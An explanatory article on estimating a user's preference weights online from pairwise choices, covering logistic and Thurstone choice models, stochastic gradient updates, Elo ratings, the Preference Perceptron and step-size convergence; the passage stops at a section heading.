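# Learning a user's preference vector online from binary choices

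## What does a binary choice say about a user's preference vector?

A preference vector is a list of weights that describes what one person likes. Many systems that adapt to their users estimate this vector from binary choices. The system shows two options, the user picks one, and the system adjusts the weights to better predict the next pick. The learning is "online" when the system adjusts the weights after every choice rather than after a batch of choices. Recommender systems learn from binary choices, as do robots, from choices between two movements, and language models, from choices between two replies.

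An assistant writes two answers to a question about spreadsheet formulas. The first has two worked examples and is 100 words long, while the second has one example and is 300 words long. The user picks the first. Tomorrow the assistant will write two answers to a different question, and it would help to predict which one this user will pick.

A single scoring model trained on everybody's choices works badly when people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared model scores the two answers about equally, which suits neither user.

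So the system keeps separate weights for each user. It turns every option into a feature vector φ, a list of d numbers. Here the features are the number of examples and the length in hundreds of words, so d = 2, and the two answers become φ₁ = (2, 1) and φ₂ = (1, 3). The preference vector θ holds the user's weight on each feature. A user who likes examples and mildly dislikes length might have θ = (1, −0.5). The utility of an option is the weighted sum θ·φ, so for this user the first answer has utility 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the second has 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The difference vector is x = φ₁ − φ₂ = (1, −2), and the utility gap is z = θ·x = 2.

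Real systems use the same arithmetic as with two hand-made features, and they differ mostly in where their features come from. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), the features are the scores that base reward functions assign to a reply, and each user's vector weights those scores. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent text, and fits a direction in the embedding space for each user.

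### From a utility gap to a probability

People do not always pick the option with the higher utility, so the sign of z is not enough to predict every choice. The model therefore adds independent random terms, g₁ and g₂, to the utilities of the first and second options. The user picks the first option when θ·φ₁ + g₁ is larger than θ·φ₂ + g₂, or equivalently when g₂ − g₁ is smaller than z.

The rest depends on the distribution of the random terms. The standard choice is the Gumbel distribution, under which the chance that g falls below a value t is exp(−e^(−t)). Hold g₁ at some value t. The first option then wins if g₂ falls below z + t, and that has probability exp(−e^(−(z+t))). Averaging over all values of t, weighted by the Gumbel density, gives

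p = ∫ exp(−e^(−(z+t))) · e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)) dt, with t running from −∞ to ∞.

The substitution s = e^(−t) reduces the integral to ∫₀^∞ exp(−s(1 + e^(−z))) ds, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the logistic function σ(z), so the choice probability is p = σ(θ·x).

In *Binary choice*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL, Lurkin justifies the Gumbel distribution this way: if the random term is the largest of many unobserved influences, such as mood or experience, it approximately follows this distribution. This reason is weak, since little suggests that these influences affect a judgment through their maximum rather than their sum. The Gumbel is probably used for convenience, because it gives the integral a closed form, which few other distributions do.

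Sums of many small influences lead to Gaussian noise instead, which is the kind of noise the subject began with. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a scale on which the impression made by each item varies from occasion to occasion along a bell curve. In the simplest version, the items' curves are independent and have the same standard deviation, so the difference between two impressions is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation √2 times as large. The probability of picking the first option is then Φ(z/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is measured in standard deviations of a single item's curve.

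The table compares the two models. Its last column uses Gaussian noise with the same spread as the logistic noise, so that the gaps are comparable.

| Utility gap z | Choice probability σ(z) | Odds for the first option | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.709 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.865 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 54.6 to 1 | 0.986 |

The spreadsheet user, with a gap of 2, should pick the shorter answer about 88 times in 100. Over this range, almost no data set would be enough to distinguish the logistic and Gaussian models, but they differ in the tails. At a gap of 8, the logistic model predicts about 335 reversals in a million choices and the Gaussian model about 5, so a single surprising answer to an apparently easy question counts far more heavily against a Gaussian model.

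### Where the model comes from

Thurstone worked with handwriting specimens, children's drawings and lifted weights. An observer who compared the same pair repeatedly would give different answers, and Thurstone used those inconsistencies to measure distance, treating two items as closer together the more often their order changed. In another paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone pointed out that the method needs no right answers. It can be used for matters of taste because it relies on proportions of similar judgments rather than correct ones.

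In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula, which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s as a way to rate tournament players. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as e^r, where r may be any number. The first item's chance of winning is then σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the modern form of the Bradley-Terry model. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book on individual choice extended the idea to larger sets of options, where an option's probability is proportional to its strength. With strengths e^(θ·φ), this becomes the softmax, or multinomial logit, formula, which *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses for a user who picks a favourite from K options. When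 K is 2, the formula reduces to the logistic function.

In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden derived the logit formula from the assumption that people maximise utility, and let that utility depend on measurable features of the options, such as travel time and cost for a commuter choosing between car and bus. He has described the work in ACCESS Magazine as drawing on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce.

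McFadden also changed the meaning of the noise. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper to their Nobel prize, the psychologists treated choice itself as random, while McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and used the random term to represent whatever the analyst has not observed about the person and the options.

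Both readings give the same formula, but they have different consequences for a system that questions one user repeatedly. Suppose it shows the same pair of options twice. If the user's judgment fluctuates, the second choice is new evidence. If the "noise" comes from a trait of the options that the features leave out, such as a joke in one of them, the user will pick the same option again and the system will learn nothing from the repeat. Most real noise is presumably a mix of the two.

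### A score for each item or a weight for each feature

Bradley and Terry's original model uses no information about an item except its identity. It gives each item a separate score, and an item has no score until it has been compared with another. This is fine for a league of twenty football teams, but it doesn't work for an assistant that writes new answers every day, because nobody has compared those answers with anything yet.

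With weights on features, the system can score an option it has never shown by measuring the option's features φ and computing θ·φ. The number of unknowns also no longer grows with the number of options. Scoring each text separately in a catalogue of 10,000 requires 9,999 unknown scores (one score can be fixed at zero), but describing the texts by two features requires only two weights. The item-by-item model is a special case in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, and the weights in θ are the items' scores.

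Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, place the two in a wider family where every user and every item has a short vector, and utility is the inner product of their vectors plus Gumbel noise. When all users share one vector, this reduces to the plain Bradley-Terry model. They learn both sets of vectors from the choices. A system that estimates θ for one user takes the item vectors as given, which makes the problem much easier, but the result then depends on the quality of the features. For example, two answers with identical features receive identical utilities, however differently the user feels about them.

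The reward models used to train today's chatbots have much the same structure. Lambert describes the usual design as a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's final internal state into a single score. The internal state corresponds to φ and the linear layer to θ, although training usually adjusts both.

### Log loss, and why this is logistic regression

To compare candidate values of θ, the system asks how probable each one makes the answers it has seen. Write y = 1 when the user picks the first option and y = 0 when the user picks the second. A candidate θ gives the recorded choice probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole sequence, called the likelihood, is the product of these terms. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so the usual practice is to take the logarithm and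 change its sign, which gives the total log loss:

L(θ) = −Σ [ y log σ(θ·x) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·x)) ], summed over the answers.

The θ that minimizes log loss also maximizes the likelihood. Log loss heavily penalizes confident predictions that are wrong. At a gap of 4, the loss is 0.018 if the user picks the first option and 4.018 if the user picks the second. An even prediction has a loss of 0.693 either way.

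Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes the linear preference model as logistic regression on feature differences. The inputs are the difference vectors, the labels are the choices, and the coefficients are the user's weights.

The only difference from textbook logistic regression is that there is no intercept. Which option counts as "first" depends only on the layout. Swapping the two turns x into −x and y into 1 − y, and because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the loss stays the same. An intercept would break that symmetry by giving the first position an advantage. A designer who suspects that users favour the option on the left can add an intercept to measure that bias.

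Three choices by the spreadsheet user show how the loss can favor the wrong vector. The first is the choice already described, with x = (1, −2). In the second pair, the answers have equally many examples but the first is 200 words shorter, so x = (0, −2), and the user picks it. In the third, the answers are equally long but the first has one more example, so x = (1, 0), and the user picks the second. Under the true vector (1, −0.5), the gaps are 2, 1 and 1, and the losses are 0.127, 0.313 and 1.313, for a total of 1.75. Guessing evenly every time would give a total of 2.08. But the vector (−1, −1), which belongs to someone who dislikes examples, gives only 0.75, and doubling it to (−2, −2) lowers the total to 0.27. Lengthening it further always lowers the loss, because the vector already favors the chosen answer in all three pairs. Because one of the three choices went against the user's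 true preference by chance, the best fit has the wrong sign on the first weight and no finite length.

### What the system cannot learn from choices

A single answer gives information about θ only along the direction of x. The first pick, with x = (1, −2), multiplies the odds of the true vector (1, −0.5) over its opposite, (−1, 0.5), by 7.4. But the vector (3, 0.5) also has a gap of 2, so it gives the pick the same probability of 0.881, although it describes a user who likes long answers. Any change to θ at right angles to x leaves the gap unchanged. Answers to pairs with different directions of x eventually remove this ambiguity, but two other ambiguities remain no matter how many answers the user gives.

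Binary choices don't reveal the overall level of a user's utilities. A constant added to every option's utility cancels in the gap between two options, as both Lurkin and Lambert note, so it doesn't change the choice probabilities. The system can therefore learn that a user prefers one answer to another without learning that the user thinks both are useless. Any feature that has the same value in both options also cancels. If both answers are always in English, the entry for language in x is always zero, and the choices contain no information about how much the user cares about language.

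The other ambiguity concerns the length of θ. Users differ in how reliably they pick the option they like better, and a fuller version of the model represents this with a choice sharpness β, so that p = σ(β θ·x). The spreadsheet user's gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.731 at β = 0.5 and 0.982 at β = 2. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that β near zero makes every choice a coin flip, while a very large β makes the user pick the option with higher utility every time. But because β and θ enter the formula only as a product, a user with strong tastes and careless clicks produces the same data as one with weak tastes and careful clicks, and no statistical method can separate them.

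The usual remedy is to set β to 1, so that the length of θ reflects the sharpness as well. Thurstone did something equivalent in 1927 by taking one specimen as the zero of the scale and the spread of its impressions as the unit. Bierlaire warns that the sharpness still exists even though the data cannot isolate it, and that it matters when someone applies the model in a new setting. A vector estimated from a person's careful answers at a desk will be too long for the same person answering hurriedly on a train. It will still rank the options correctly, but its probabilities will be too extreme.

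Whether a test detects that the vector is too long depends on the metric. *Reward Basis Decomposition* reports the share of held-out pairs in which the user's preferred option has the higher score. This share depends only on the sign of the gap between the two scores, so making the vector ten times too long doesn't change it. Log loss, however, penalizes the excess length.

If a user were perfectly consistent, each answer would reveal only whether the gap is positive or negative, and the system could tell a slight preference from an overwhelming one only by comparing it with others. The size of a gap is meaningful because users make mistakes, and make them less often as the gap widens.

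### The assumptions

The model depends on four assumptions. The first is that utility is linear in the features. In the example, 200 extra words lower the user's utility by one unit whether the answer grows from 100 words to 300 or from 1,000 to 1,200. No θ over those two features can represent a user who wants about 200 words. Adding the square of the length as a third feature would fix this, so the assumption is really that the model has the right features. Even then, a single sum may be too simple. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists several conflicting utilities in one person among the reasons people depart from the standard picture.

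The second assumption is that θ is fixed, so the same weights must hold for a tax question and a poem, and from one month to the next. But in the language-model setting, RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as drifting during and after labelling and as dependent on context and framing.

Third, the answers are independent given the pairs and θ, which is why the likelihood is a product. This fails when a user remembers yesterday's pick and repeats it to be consistent. It also fails with the hidden joke, which makes a repeated question worthless. In both cases the system counts the same evidence twice.

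Fourth, the noise depends only on the gap. In every pair with a gap of 2, the user chooses the preferred option with probability 0.881. Because gaps add up, this constrains the probabilities across pairs. If a user prefers A to B with probability 0.731, a gap of 1, and B to C with the same probability, then under the model they must prefer A to C with probability 0.881. Thurstone's full law was more permissive because it gave each item its own spread and let the two impressions in a pair be correlated. Thurstone recommended the equal-spread version only for "rather coarse scaling".

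This simplification makes the logistic model inaccurate when two options are very similar. Suppose one answer is a copy of another with a single typing error corrected. The correction adds little utility, perhaps 0.1 units, so the two versions would do almost equally well against a quite different third answer. But when readers compare the two versions directly, nearly everyone picks the corrected one, because whatever else they like or dislike about one version applies to the other as well and cancels out. The logistic model cannot represent this shared noise, and for a utility gap of 0.1 it predicts that readers will choose the corrected version only 52.5% of the time.

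## What does one stochastic gradient update do?

Log loss lets the system compare two candidate preference vectors, and gradient descent is the standard way to get from a poor candidate to a better one. It finds the direction of change in θ that lowers the loss fastest and moves θ a short distance in that direction. For a binary choice, this direction is simple enough to compute by hand.

### Deriving the update

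Take a single answer with difference vector x and choice y. Its log loss is

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), with p = σ(z) and z = θ·x.

The loss L depends on θ only through the utility gap z, so by the chain rule, its gradient with respect to θ is the derivative of L with respect to z times the gradient of z with respect to θ.

The logistic function has slope p(1 − p), so log p has slope 1 − p and log(1 − p) has slope −p. This gives

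dL/dz = −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p = p − y.

The gap is the sum θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, so a small increase in one weight raises z by that increase times the matching entry of x. The gradient of z is therefore x itself, and the gradient of the loss is (p − y)x. This is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The system moves the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the step size η:

θ ← θ + η(y − p)x.

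A stochastic gradient update takes one step per answer, using only that answer's gradient and starting from the previous estimate. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the answers for each step and repeats until the estimate settles (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019, *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*).

The derivation does not depend on why the system showed this pair. The same is true in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), whose choice model covers pairs that the system selects based on earlier answers.

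### The surprise and the difference vector

The factor y − p is the surprise, the observed choice minus the predicted probability. Suppose the model gives the first option a probability of 0.9. If the user picks it, the surprise is 0.1 and the estimate barely moves. If the user picks the second, the surprise is −0.9 and the estimate moves nine times as far in the opposite direction.

These two cases balance when the prediction is right, because over ten such choices, nine surprises of 0.1 and one of −0.9 add up to zero. If the user picks the first option with probability q, the average surprise is q − p, so on average the updates move the prediction towards q. A single answer moves the estimate even when it is exactly right, because y is always 0 or 1 and p is strictly between them.

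The update moves the weights along the difference vector x. If a feature has the same value in both options, its entry in x is zero and its weight doesn't change. Each of the other weights changes in proportion to how much the options differ on that feature, because a single choice doesn't show which difference mattered to the user.

The size of the update also depends on the length of x, and therefore on the units of the features. In the spreadsheet example, the length feature was in hundreds of words and the first pair had x = (1, −2). Measured in single words, the same pair has x = (1, −200). With θ at zero and η = 0.5, the user's pick would change the estimate to (0.25, −50), and the predicted gap for that pair would rise from 0 to about 10,000. A designer therefore has to put the features on comparable scales before the first update.

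### Pseudocode and cost

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
θ ← vector of d zeros
for each pair shown to the user:
    x ← φ₁ − φ₂
    p ← 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x))
    y ← 1 if the user picks the first option, else 0
    θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + η(y − p)x
    discard x and y
```

The number λ controls an optional shrinkage term, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and helps when there are too many features for the number of answers. Setting λ = 0 gives the plain update. In Stanford's course, the term comes from a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the length of the vector, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior belief that the weights are near zero.

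Each update takes about d multiplications to compute the gap and another d to change the weights. The only thing stored is θ, a list of d numbers that does not grow with the number of answers. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,096 features from the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model. At that size, an update takes roughly 20,000 arithmetic operations, and θ occupies 16 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. Generating the two replies requires far more computation than the update.

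### Three updates by hand

Let the three features of a reply be concision, formality and use of examples. The system starts from θ = (0, 0, 0) with η = 0.5 and no shrinkage.

In the first pair, the first reply is one unit more concise and uses examples one unit less, so x = (1, 0, −1). The user picks the first reply. The starting estimate gives every pair a gap of zero, so p = 0.5 and the surprise is 0.5. Half the surprise is 0.25, so the new estimate is 0.25x = (0.25, 0, −0.25).

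In the second pair, the first reply is more concise and more formal, with x = (1, 1, 0), but the user picks the second. The gap was 0.25, so the model gave the first reply probability p = 0.562. The surprise is −0.562, and the update subtracts 0.281 from each of the weights on concision and formality.

In the third pair, the first reply is less formal and has fewer examples than the second, so x = (0, −1, −1), and the user picks it. The gap is 0.281 + 0.25 = 0.531, which gives this pick a probability of p = 0.630. The surprise is therefore only 1 − p = 0.370, and the update subtracts 0.185 from each of the weights on formality and examples.

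| Answer | x | y | p | y − p | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | (0.25, 0, −0.25) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.562 | −0.562 | (−0.031, −0.281, −0.25) |
| 3 | (0, −1, −1) | 1 | 0.630 | 0.370 | (−0.031, −0.466, −0.435) |

The final estimate describes a user who dislikes formality and examples and hardly cares about concision. In all three pairs, it ranks the reply the user picked above the other, and it lowers the total log loss on the three choices from 2.08 to 1.33.

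The small negative weight on concision, however, reflects only the order of the answers. The user chose the more concise reply once and rejected it once, and the rejection changed the weight more only because it came second, when the model already assigned a higher probability to the opposite choice. Reversing the order of the same three answers gives an estimate of about (0.027, −0.469, −0.496), with a positive weight on concision.

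### Elo ratings in chess

The Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess in the late 1950s and the international chess federation, FIDE, later adopted, uses this update. It has one indicator feature per player, as in the item-by-item Bradley-Terry model, so θ is the list of ratings. When two players meet, x has a 1 for the first player, a −1 for the second and zeros for everyone else, so the gap z is the difference between their ratings. The update adds η(y − p) to the first player's rating and subtracts the same amount from the second's.

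The FIDE rating regulations (2023) calculate a rating change by multiplying a coefficient K by the score minus the expected score. K is 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. Chess ratings use a larger scale than θ, since by convention a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On the scale used here, the three values of K correspond to step sizes of about 0.23, 0.12 and 0.06. The η of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to a K of about 87, which would make chess ratings fluctuate widely.

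A 2025 dispute over chess ratings shows what happens when p is wrong. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, won all 11 of his games against opponents rated 2250 or lower. FIDE was treating every rating gap above 400 points as 400, which gives an expected score of 0.92, so each win earned him 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points. When a player rated 2750 meets one rated 2250, the table puts the true expected score at 0.96, so the cap would raise the stronger player's rating by an average of 0.4 points per game even if their chess did not improve. Since October 2025, FIDE has used the real gap for players rated 2650 or above.

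Elo did not derive his update rule from a likelihood. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) quotes his view that "the logic of the equation is evident without algebraic demonstration", then derives the rule as a gradient step with learning rate K.

### Why only the logistic curve works

Elo's rule uses a curve P(z) to convert a rating gap into an expected score. Any curve that rises symmetrically from 0 to 1 would give a usable rule, but Szczecinski (2026) proves in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* that only one family of curves makes the rule a true gradient step on the likelihood.

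The proof repeats the derivation above without assuming the logistic function. If P′ is the slope of P, the log-likelihood of one result has the slope

y · P′/P − (1 − y) · P′/(1 − P) = (y − P) · P′/[P(1 − P)].

Elo's rule uses only the surprise y − P, so it matches the gradient update, up to a constant that the step size can absorb, exactly when P′/[P(1 − P)] has the same value c at every gap z. Integrating dP/[P(1 − P)] = c dz gives log[P/(1 − P)] = cz + b. Two equally rated players must each have an even chance, so b = 0. Solving for P gives σ(cz), a logistic curve whose scale is set by c.

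Elo's own curve was Gaussian, following Thurstone. For that curve, the extra factor is 1.60 at a gap of zero, 2.43 at two standard deviations and 3.29 at three, so Elo's rule updates too little after big upsets compared with a true likelihood step. FIDE's published table still looks Gaussian, with 0.92 at a gap of 400 points where the logistic formula gives 0.909, so official chess ratings only approximate likelihood ascent. Szczecinski thinks this matters little in practice because stochastic gradient steps are approximate anyway. That seems right for most games, but a preference model that replaces the logistic function with Thurstone's Gaussian also needs the extra factor in its update.

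### The Preference Perceptron

A simpler rule leaves out the probability. In *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011), Shivaswamy and Joachims consider a system that shows the option it currently rates highest and a user who responds with a better one. For example, a service recommends one film and the user rents another. Their Preference Perceptron adds the features of the user's option minus those of the system's option to the estimate, so the surprise is in effect always 1, however confident the model was.

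This rule gives (0, −2, −2) when applied to the three answers above. If the user then makes the third choice another hundred times, the perceptron's gap for that pair grows from 4 to 204. The logistic update gets smaller as its predictions improve, so its gap rises only from 0.9 to about 4.6 over the same hundred answers.

In its intended setting, the perceptron does not run away like this. When the user accepts the system's suggestion, the difference and the update are both zero, so the estimate changes only after a correction. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) uses this fact in a short proof that the rule works. At every correction, the estimate had rated the system's option at least as highly as the user's, which limits how much the update can lengthen the estimate. After T rounds its length is at most 2R√T, where R is the greatest length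 of any feature vector. Each correction also raises the inner product of the estimate with the true θ by exactly the utility that the user gained. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total gain from corrections is at most 2R√T times the length of θ. If each correction recovers at least a fixed fraction of the system's shortfall in utility, the average shortfall must shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

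The first step of this proof fails when the system shows a pair for some other reason and the user chooses the option the estimate already predicted. The logistic update is therefore safer for ordinary binary choices.

The perceptron's update is also a gradient step. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives it from a convex loss used in place of the number of mistakes. The update needs no step size because, when the estimate starts at zero, doubling every step doubles the estimate and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. For the same reason, the estimate's length has no meaning, so the system cannot turn the estimate into a choice probability. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) includes a variant that scales each step by a cost attached to the round, which comes from outside the preference model.

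### Refitting on every past answer

The system could instead keep all the answers and refit θ after each new one to minimize their total log loss, which removes the dependence on order. For the three worked answers, refitting with a shrinkage penalty of ½‖θ‖² gives θ ≈ (0, −0.591, −0.591). The weight on concision is exactly zero, as it should be when the evidence is balanced.

Refitting takes more computation as the history grows. Li and colleagues estimate about t log t operations for t answers, since each pass covers the whole history and a more accurate solution needs more passes. They compared refitting with a one-pass method on 6,400 pairs of chatbot replies from UltraFeedback, a data set whose preference labels come from GPT-4's ratings, not from people. Their one-pass method is a second-order variant of the plain update that also tracks how much the answers have revealed in each direction.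 With randomly selected pairs, refitting took 4,876 seconds and reached 69.5% accuracy, while the one-pass method took 1,456 seconds and reached 69.0%. In the 2011 web-search experiment, the perceptron ran in about 30 minutes. A conventional ranking method produced worse rankings and took about 20 hours, even though Shivaswamy and Joachims retrained it only when the data had grown by a tenth.

The largest public test of online updates on human preferences was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between replies from two language models. It first ranked the models with online Elo updates, but the ratings varied so much with the order of the votes that the group behind the site shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the results. After more than 130,000 votes, the group switched to a refitted Bradley-Terry model, which gave "significantly more stable ratings", according to LMSYS's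 *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The group explained that chess needs an online rule because players' strength changes, whereas most of the language models on the site do not change, and the group had every vote on file. The site's open-source ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, also fits the Bradley-Terry model to stored votes.

For a single user, computing time is a weak reason to avoid refitting, since a phone can refit a model with 20 features to 300 answers in a fraction of a second. Online updates are more attractive when a service has millions of users or thousands of features, when its operator would rather not store each person's choices, or when tastes change and old answers should count for less over time.

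### Convexity

Refitting and online updates both rely on the log loss being convex, or bowl-shaped. The slope of one answer's loss with respect to the gap is p − y, and this slope increases with the gap at the rate p(1 − p), which is always positive. If θ moves in some direction v, the gap changes at the rate v·x, so the loss has second derivative p(1 − p)(v·x)² along v, which is never negative. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the total loss over any set of answers is convex too.

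When the total loss is convex, if no small change to θ lowers it, no large change does either. Gradient descent therefore won't get stuck in a poor solution because of where it starts, and zero is as safe a starting point as any. This guarantee requires fixed features, so it doesn't hold when a neural network learns its features and final weights together.

The log-likelihood may be flat in some directions, however. The third difference vector in the worked example equals the first minus the second, so all three lie in one plane, and the direction (1, −1, 1) is at right angles to them. Adding any multiple of it to θ leaves all three predictions unchanged. The online estimate never moves along this direction, because every update adds a multiple of a difference vector x. Chess ratings also have a flat direction, since adding 100 points to every player changes no prediction. The log-likelihood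 is always concave, though Stanford's slides describe it as concave "when the comparison graph is connected", meaning that a chain of games links every player to every other. Without such a chain, there are more flat directions, because the games don't determine the rating gap between unconnected groups of players.

The loss may also have no minimum. The vector (0, −1, −1) favours the chosen reply in all three worked pairs, so making it longer always lowers the loss, as happened with the spreadsheet user. A shrinkage penalty fixes both problems, and Arena gives uniqueness as one reason for including one.

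The loss is convex, so it lies on or above its tangents. If some vector, perhaps the user's true θ, gives the latest answer a lower loss than the current estimate does, the update must therefore point at least partly towards that vector. A small enough step brings the estimate closer to it, but too large a step can carry the estimate past it. An answer that goes against the user's real preference can push the estimate away from the true θ, as the second worked answer would for a user who likes concision and formality.

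## How should the step size be set, and how fast does the estimate converge?

Suppose the system's estimate for the spreadsheet user is exactly right, at (1, −0.5), and it shows the pair with x = (1, −2), which has a gap of 2. About one time in eight, the user picks the second option by chance. With a step size of 0.5, that answer lowers the estimated gap by 0.5 × 0.881 × 5 = 2.2, where 5 is the squared length of x, and the system then predicts that the user will prefer the second option. With a step size of 0.05, the gap falls only to 1.78. But small steps are slow at the start, and from an estimate of zero the system would need dozens of answers to this pair before the gap came near 2.

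The step size should therefore be large for early answers, when the estimate is far from θ, and small for later ones, when most of the difference between each answer and its prediction is due to chance. When to reduce it depends on how much each answer reveals about θ.

### Curvature and the information matrix

The convexity argument used the second derivative of one answer's log loss along a direction v, which is p(1 − p)(v·x)². This equals vᵀ[p(1 − p)xxᵀ]v, and the matrix in brackets, whose entry in row i and column j is p(1 − p)xᵢxⱼ, is the answer's curvature. If the curvature is large in some direction, a small change in θ along it noticeably changes the recorded answer's probability, so the answer helps estimate θ precisely in that direction.

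| Utility gap z | p(1 − p) | Share of the value at a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | about 1/14 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | about 1/750 |

For the same x, an answer at a gap of 4 contributes about one fourteenth as much curvature as an answer at a gap of 0. At a gap of 4, the user nearly always picks the expected option, so we usually learn little from the answer. We would learn a lot from an unexpected pick, but those are rare.

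When the model is correct, the factor p(1 − p) is also the average squared surprise. The surprise is 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, so its average square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The covariance of the noise in the updates therefore equals the curvature of the loss.

The information matrix is the sum of the curvatures of all the answers. Suppose the spreadsheet user answers 100 times about the pair with x = (1, −2), where the gap is 2, and 100 times about a pair with x = (1, 2), where the gap is 0. The information matrix then has rows (35.5, 29.0) and (29.0, 142.0). Its inverse approximates the covariance of the refitted estimate, giving standard errors of 0.18 for the weight on examples and 0.09 for the weight on length. If all 200 answers had been about the first pair, the matrix would be zero along the direction (2, 1), which is at right angles to (1,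 −2), so it would have no inverse.

The average curvature per answer, H, is the information matrix divided by the number of answers. Its smallest eigenvalue, μ, is the curvature in the flattest direction, where the system learns most slowly.

### Decaying steps

In 1951, Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro gave two conditions under which noisy updates of this kind converge to the right value. The step sizes η₁, η₂, … must add up to infinity, and their squares must add up to a finite number.

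The first condition allows the estimate to move any distance from its starting point. Let R be the greatest length of any difference vector. The surprise is always smaller than 1, so update number t moves the estimate by less than η_t R. If η_t = 0.5/t², the steps add up to about 0.82. With R = 1, the estimate then stays within that distance of its starting point, however many choices the user makes. The second condition limits the noise. The random part of each update has a variance proportional to η_t², so when the squares have a finite sum, the total noise from the remaining updates eventually becomes negligible.

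Steps of C/t meet both conditions, but the estimate can converge extremely slowly if C is too small. In the flattest direction, update t removes on average a fraction Cμ/t of the remaining error, so about t^(−Cμ) of the initial error remains after t updates. With μ = 0.02 and C = 1, 76% of the initial error remains after a million answers. Setting C = 1/μ = 50 would make the average error shrink like 1/t, but the first steps would be 50, 25 and 17, which would move the estimate far from the true vector. The designer also usually doesn't know μ in advance.

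The usual solution is to let the steps shrink more slowly than 1/t and to report the average of all the estimates so far instead of the latest one. *Adaptivity of Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent to Local Strong Convexity for Logistic Regression* (Bach, 2013) reviews results showing that, with steps proportional to t^(−α) for any α between ½ and 1, the average eventually becomes as accurate as any unbiased estimate can be, even if the designer does not know μ. To maintain the average, the system only needs to store a second list of d numbers and, after answer t, move it 1/t of the way towards the current estimate.

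### The steady error of a constant step

Many systems keep η constant, partly so that the estimate can follow a user whose tastes change. The estimate then moves towards θ and keeps fluctuating around it without converging. When the model is correct, a short calculation gives the size of these fluctuations.

Let e be the current estimate minus the true θ. When e is small, the system's predicted probability is off by about p(1 − p)(x·e), where p is the true probability. The update therefore changes the error as follows:

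e ← e − ηp(1 − p)x(x·e) + η(y − p)x.

Averaged over pairs, the middle term is −ηHe, a pull back towards zero. The last term is pure noise, with mean zero and covariance η²H, because p(1 − p) is the average squared surprise. Once the wandering is steady, an update leaves the covariance C of the error unchanged, so

C = (I − ηH)C(I − ηH) + η²H.

Multiplying out and dropping the term η²HCH, which is negligible when η is small, leaves HC + CH = ηH, whose solution is C = (η/2)I. Each weight therefore has variance η/2, so the expected squared error over all d weights is ηd/2.

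With 20 features and η = 0.02, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the expected squared error is 0.2, so the estimate is typically about 0.45 away from θ. That is tolerable for a user whose vector has length 2. With η = 0.1, the squared error is about 1, so the estimate is off by about half that length.

The steady error is the same in every direction, even those about which the answers reveal little, because a more informative direction has both a stronger pull towards θ and more noise, and the two effects cancel. The time taken to reach that error depends on the direction's curvature h. The initial error shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/(ηh) answers. For h = 0.2, this takes 250 answers at η = 0.02 and 50 at η = 0.1. For h = 0.002, it takes 25,000 and 5,000. Most users would give up long before that, so the error in such a direction is mainly what remains of the initial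 error.

### Noise in Elo ratings

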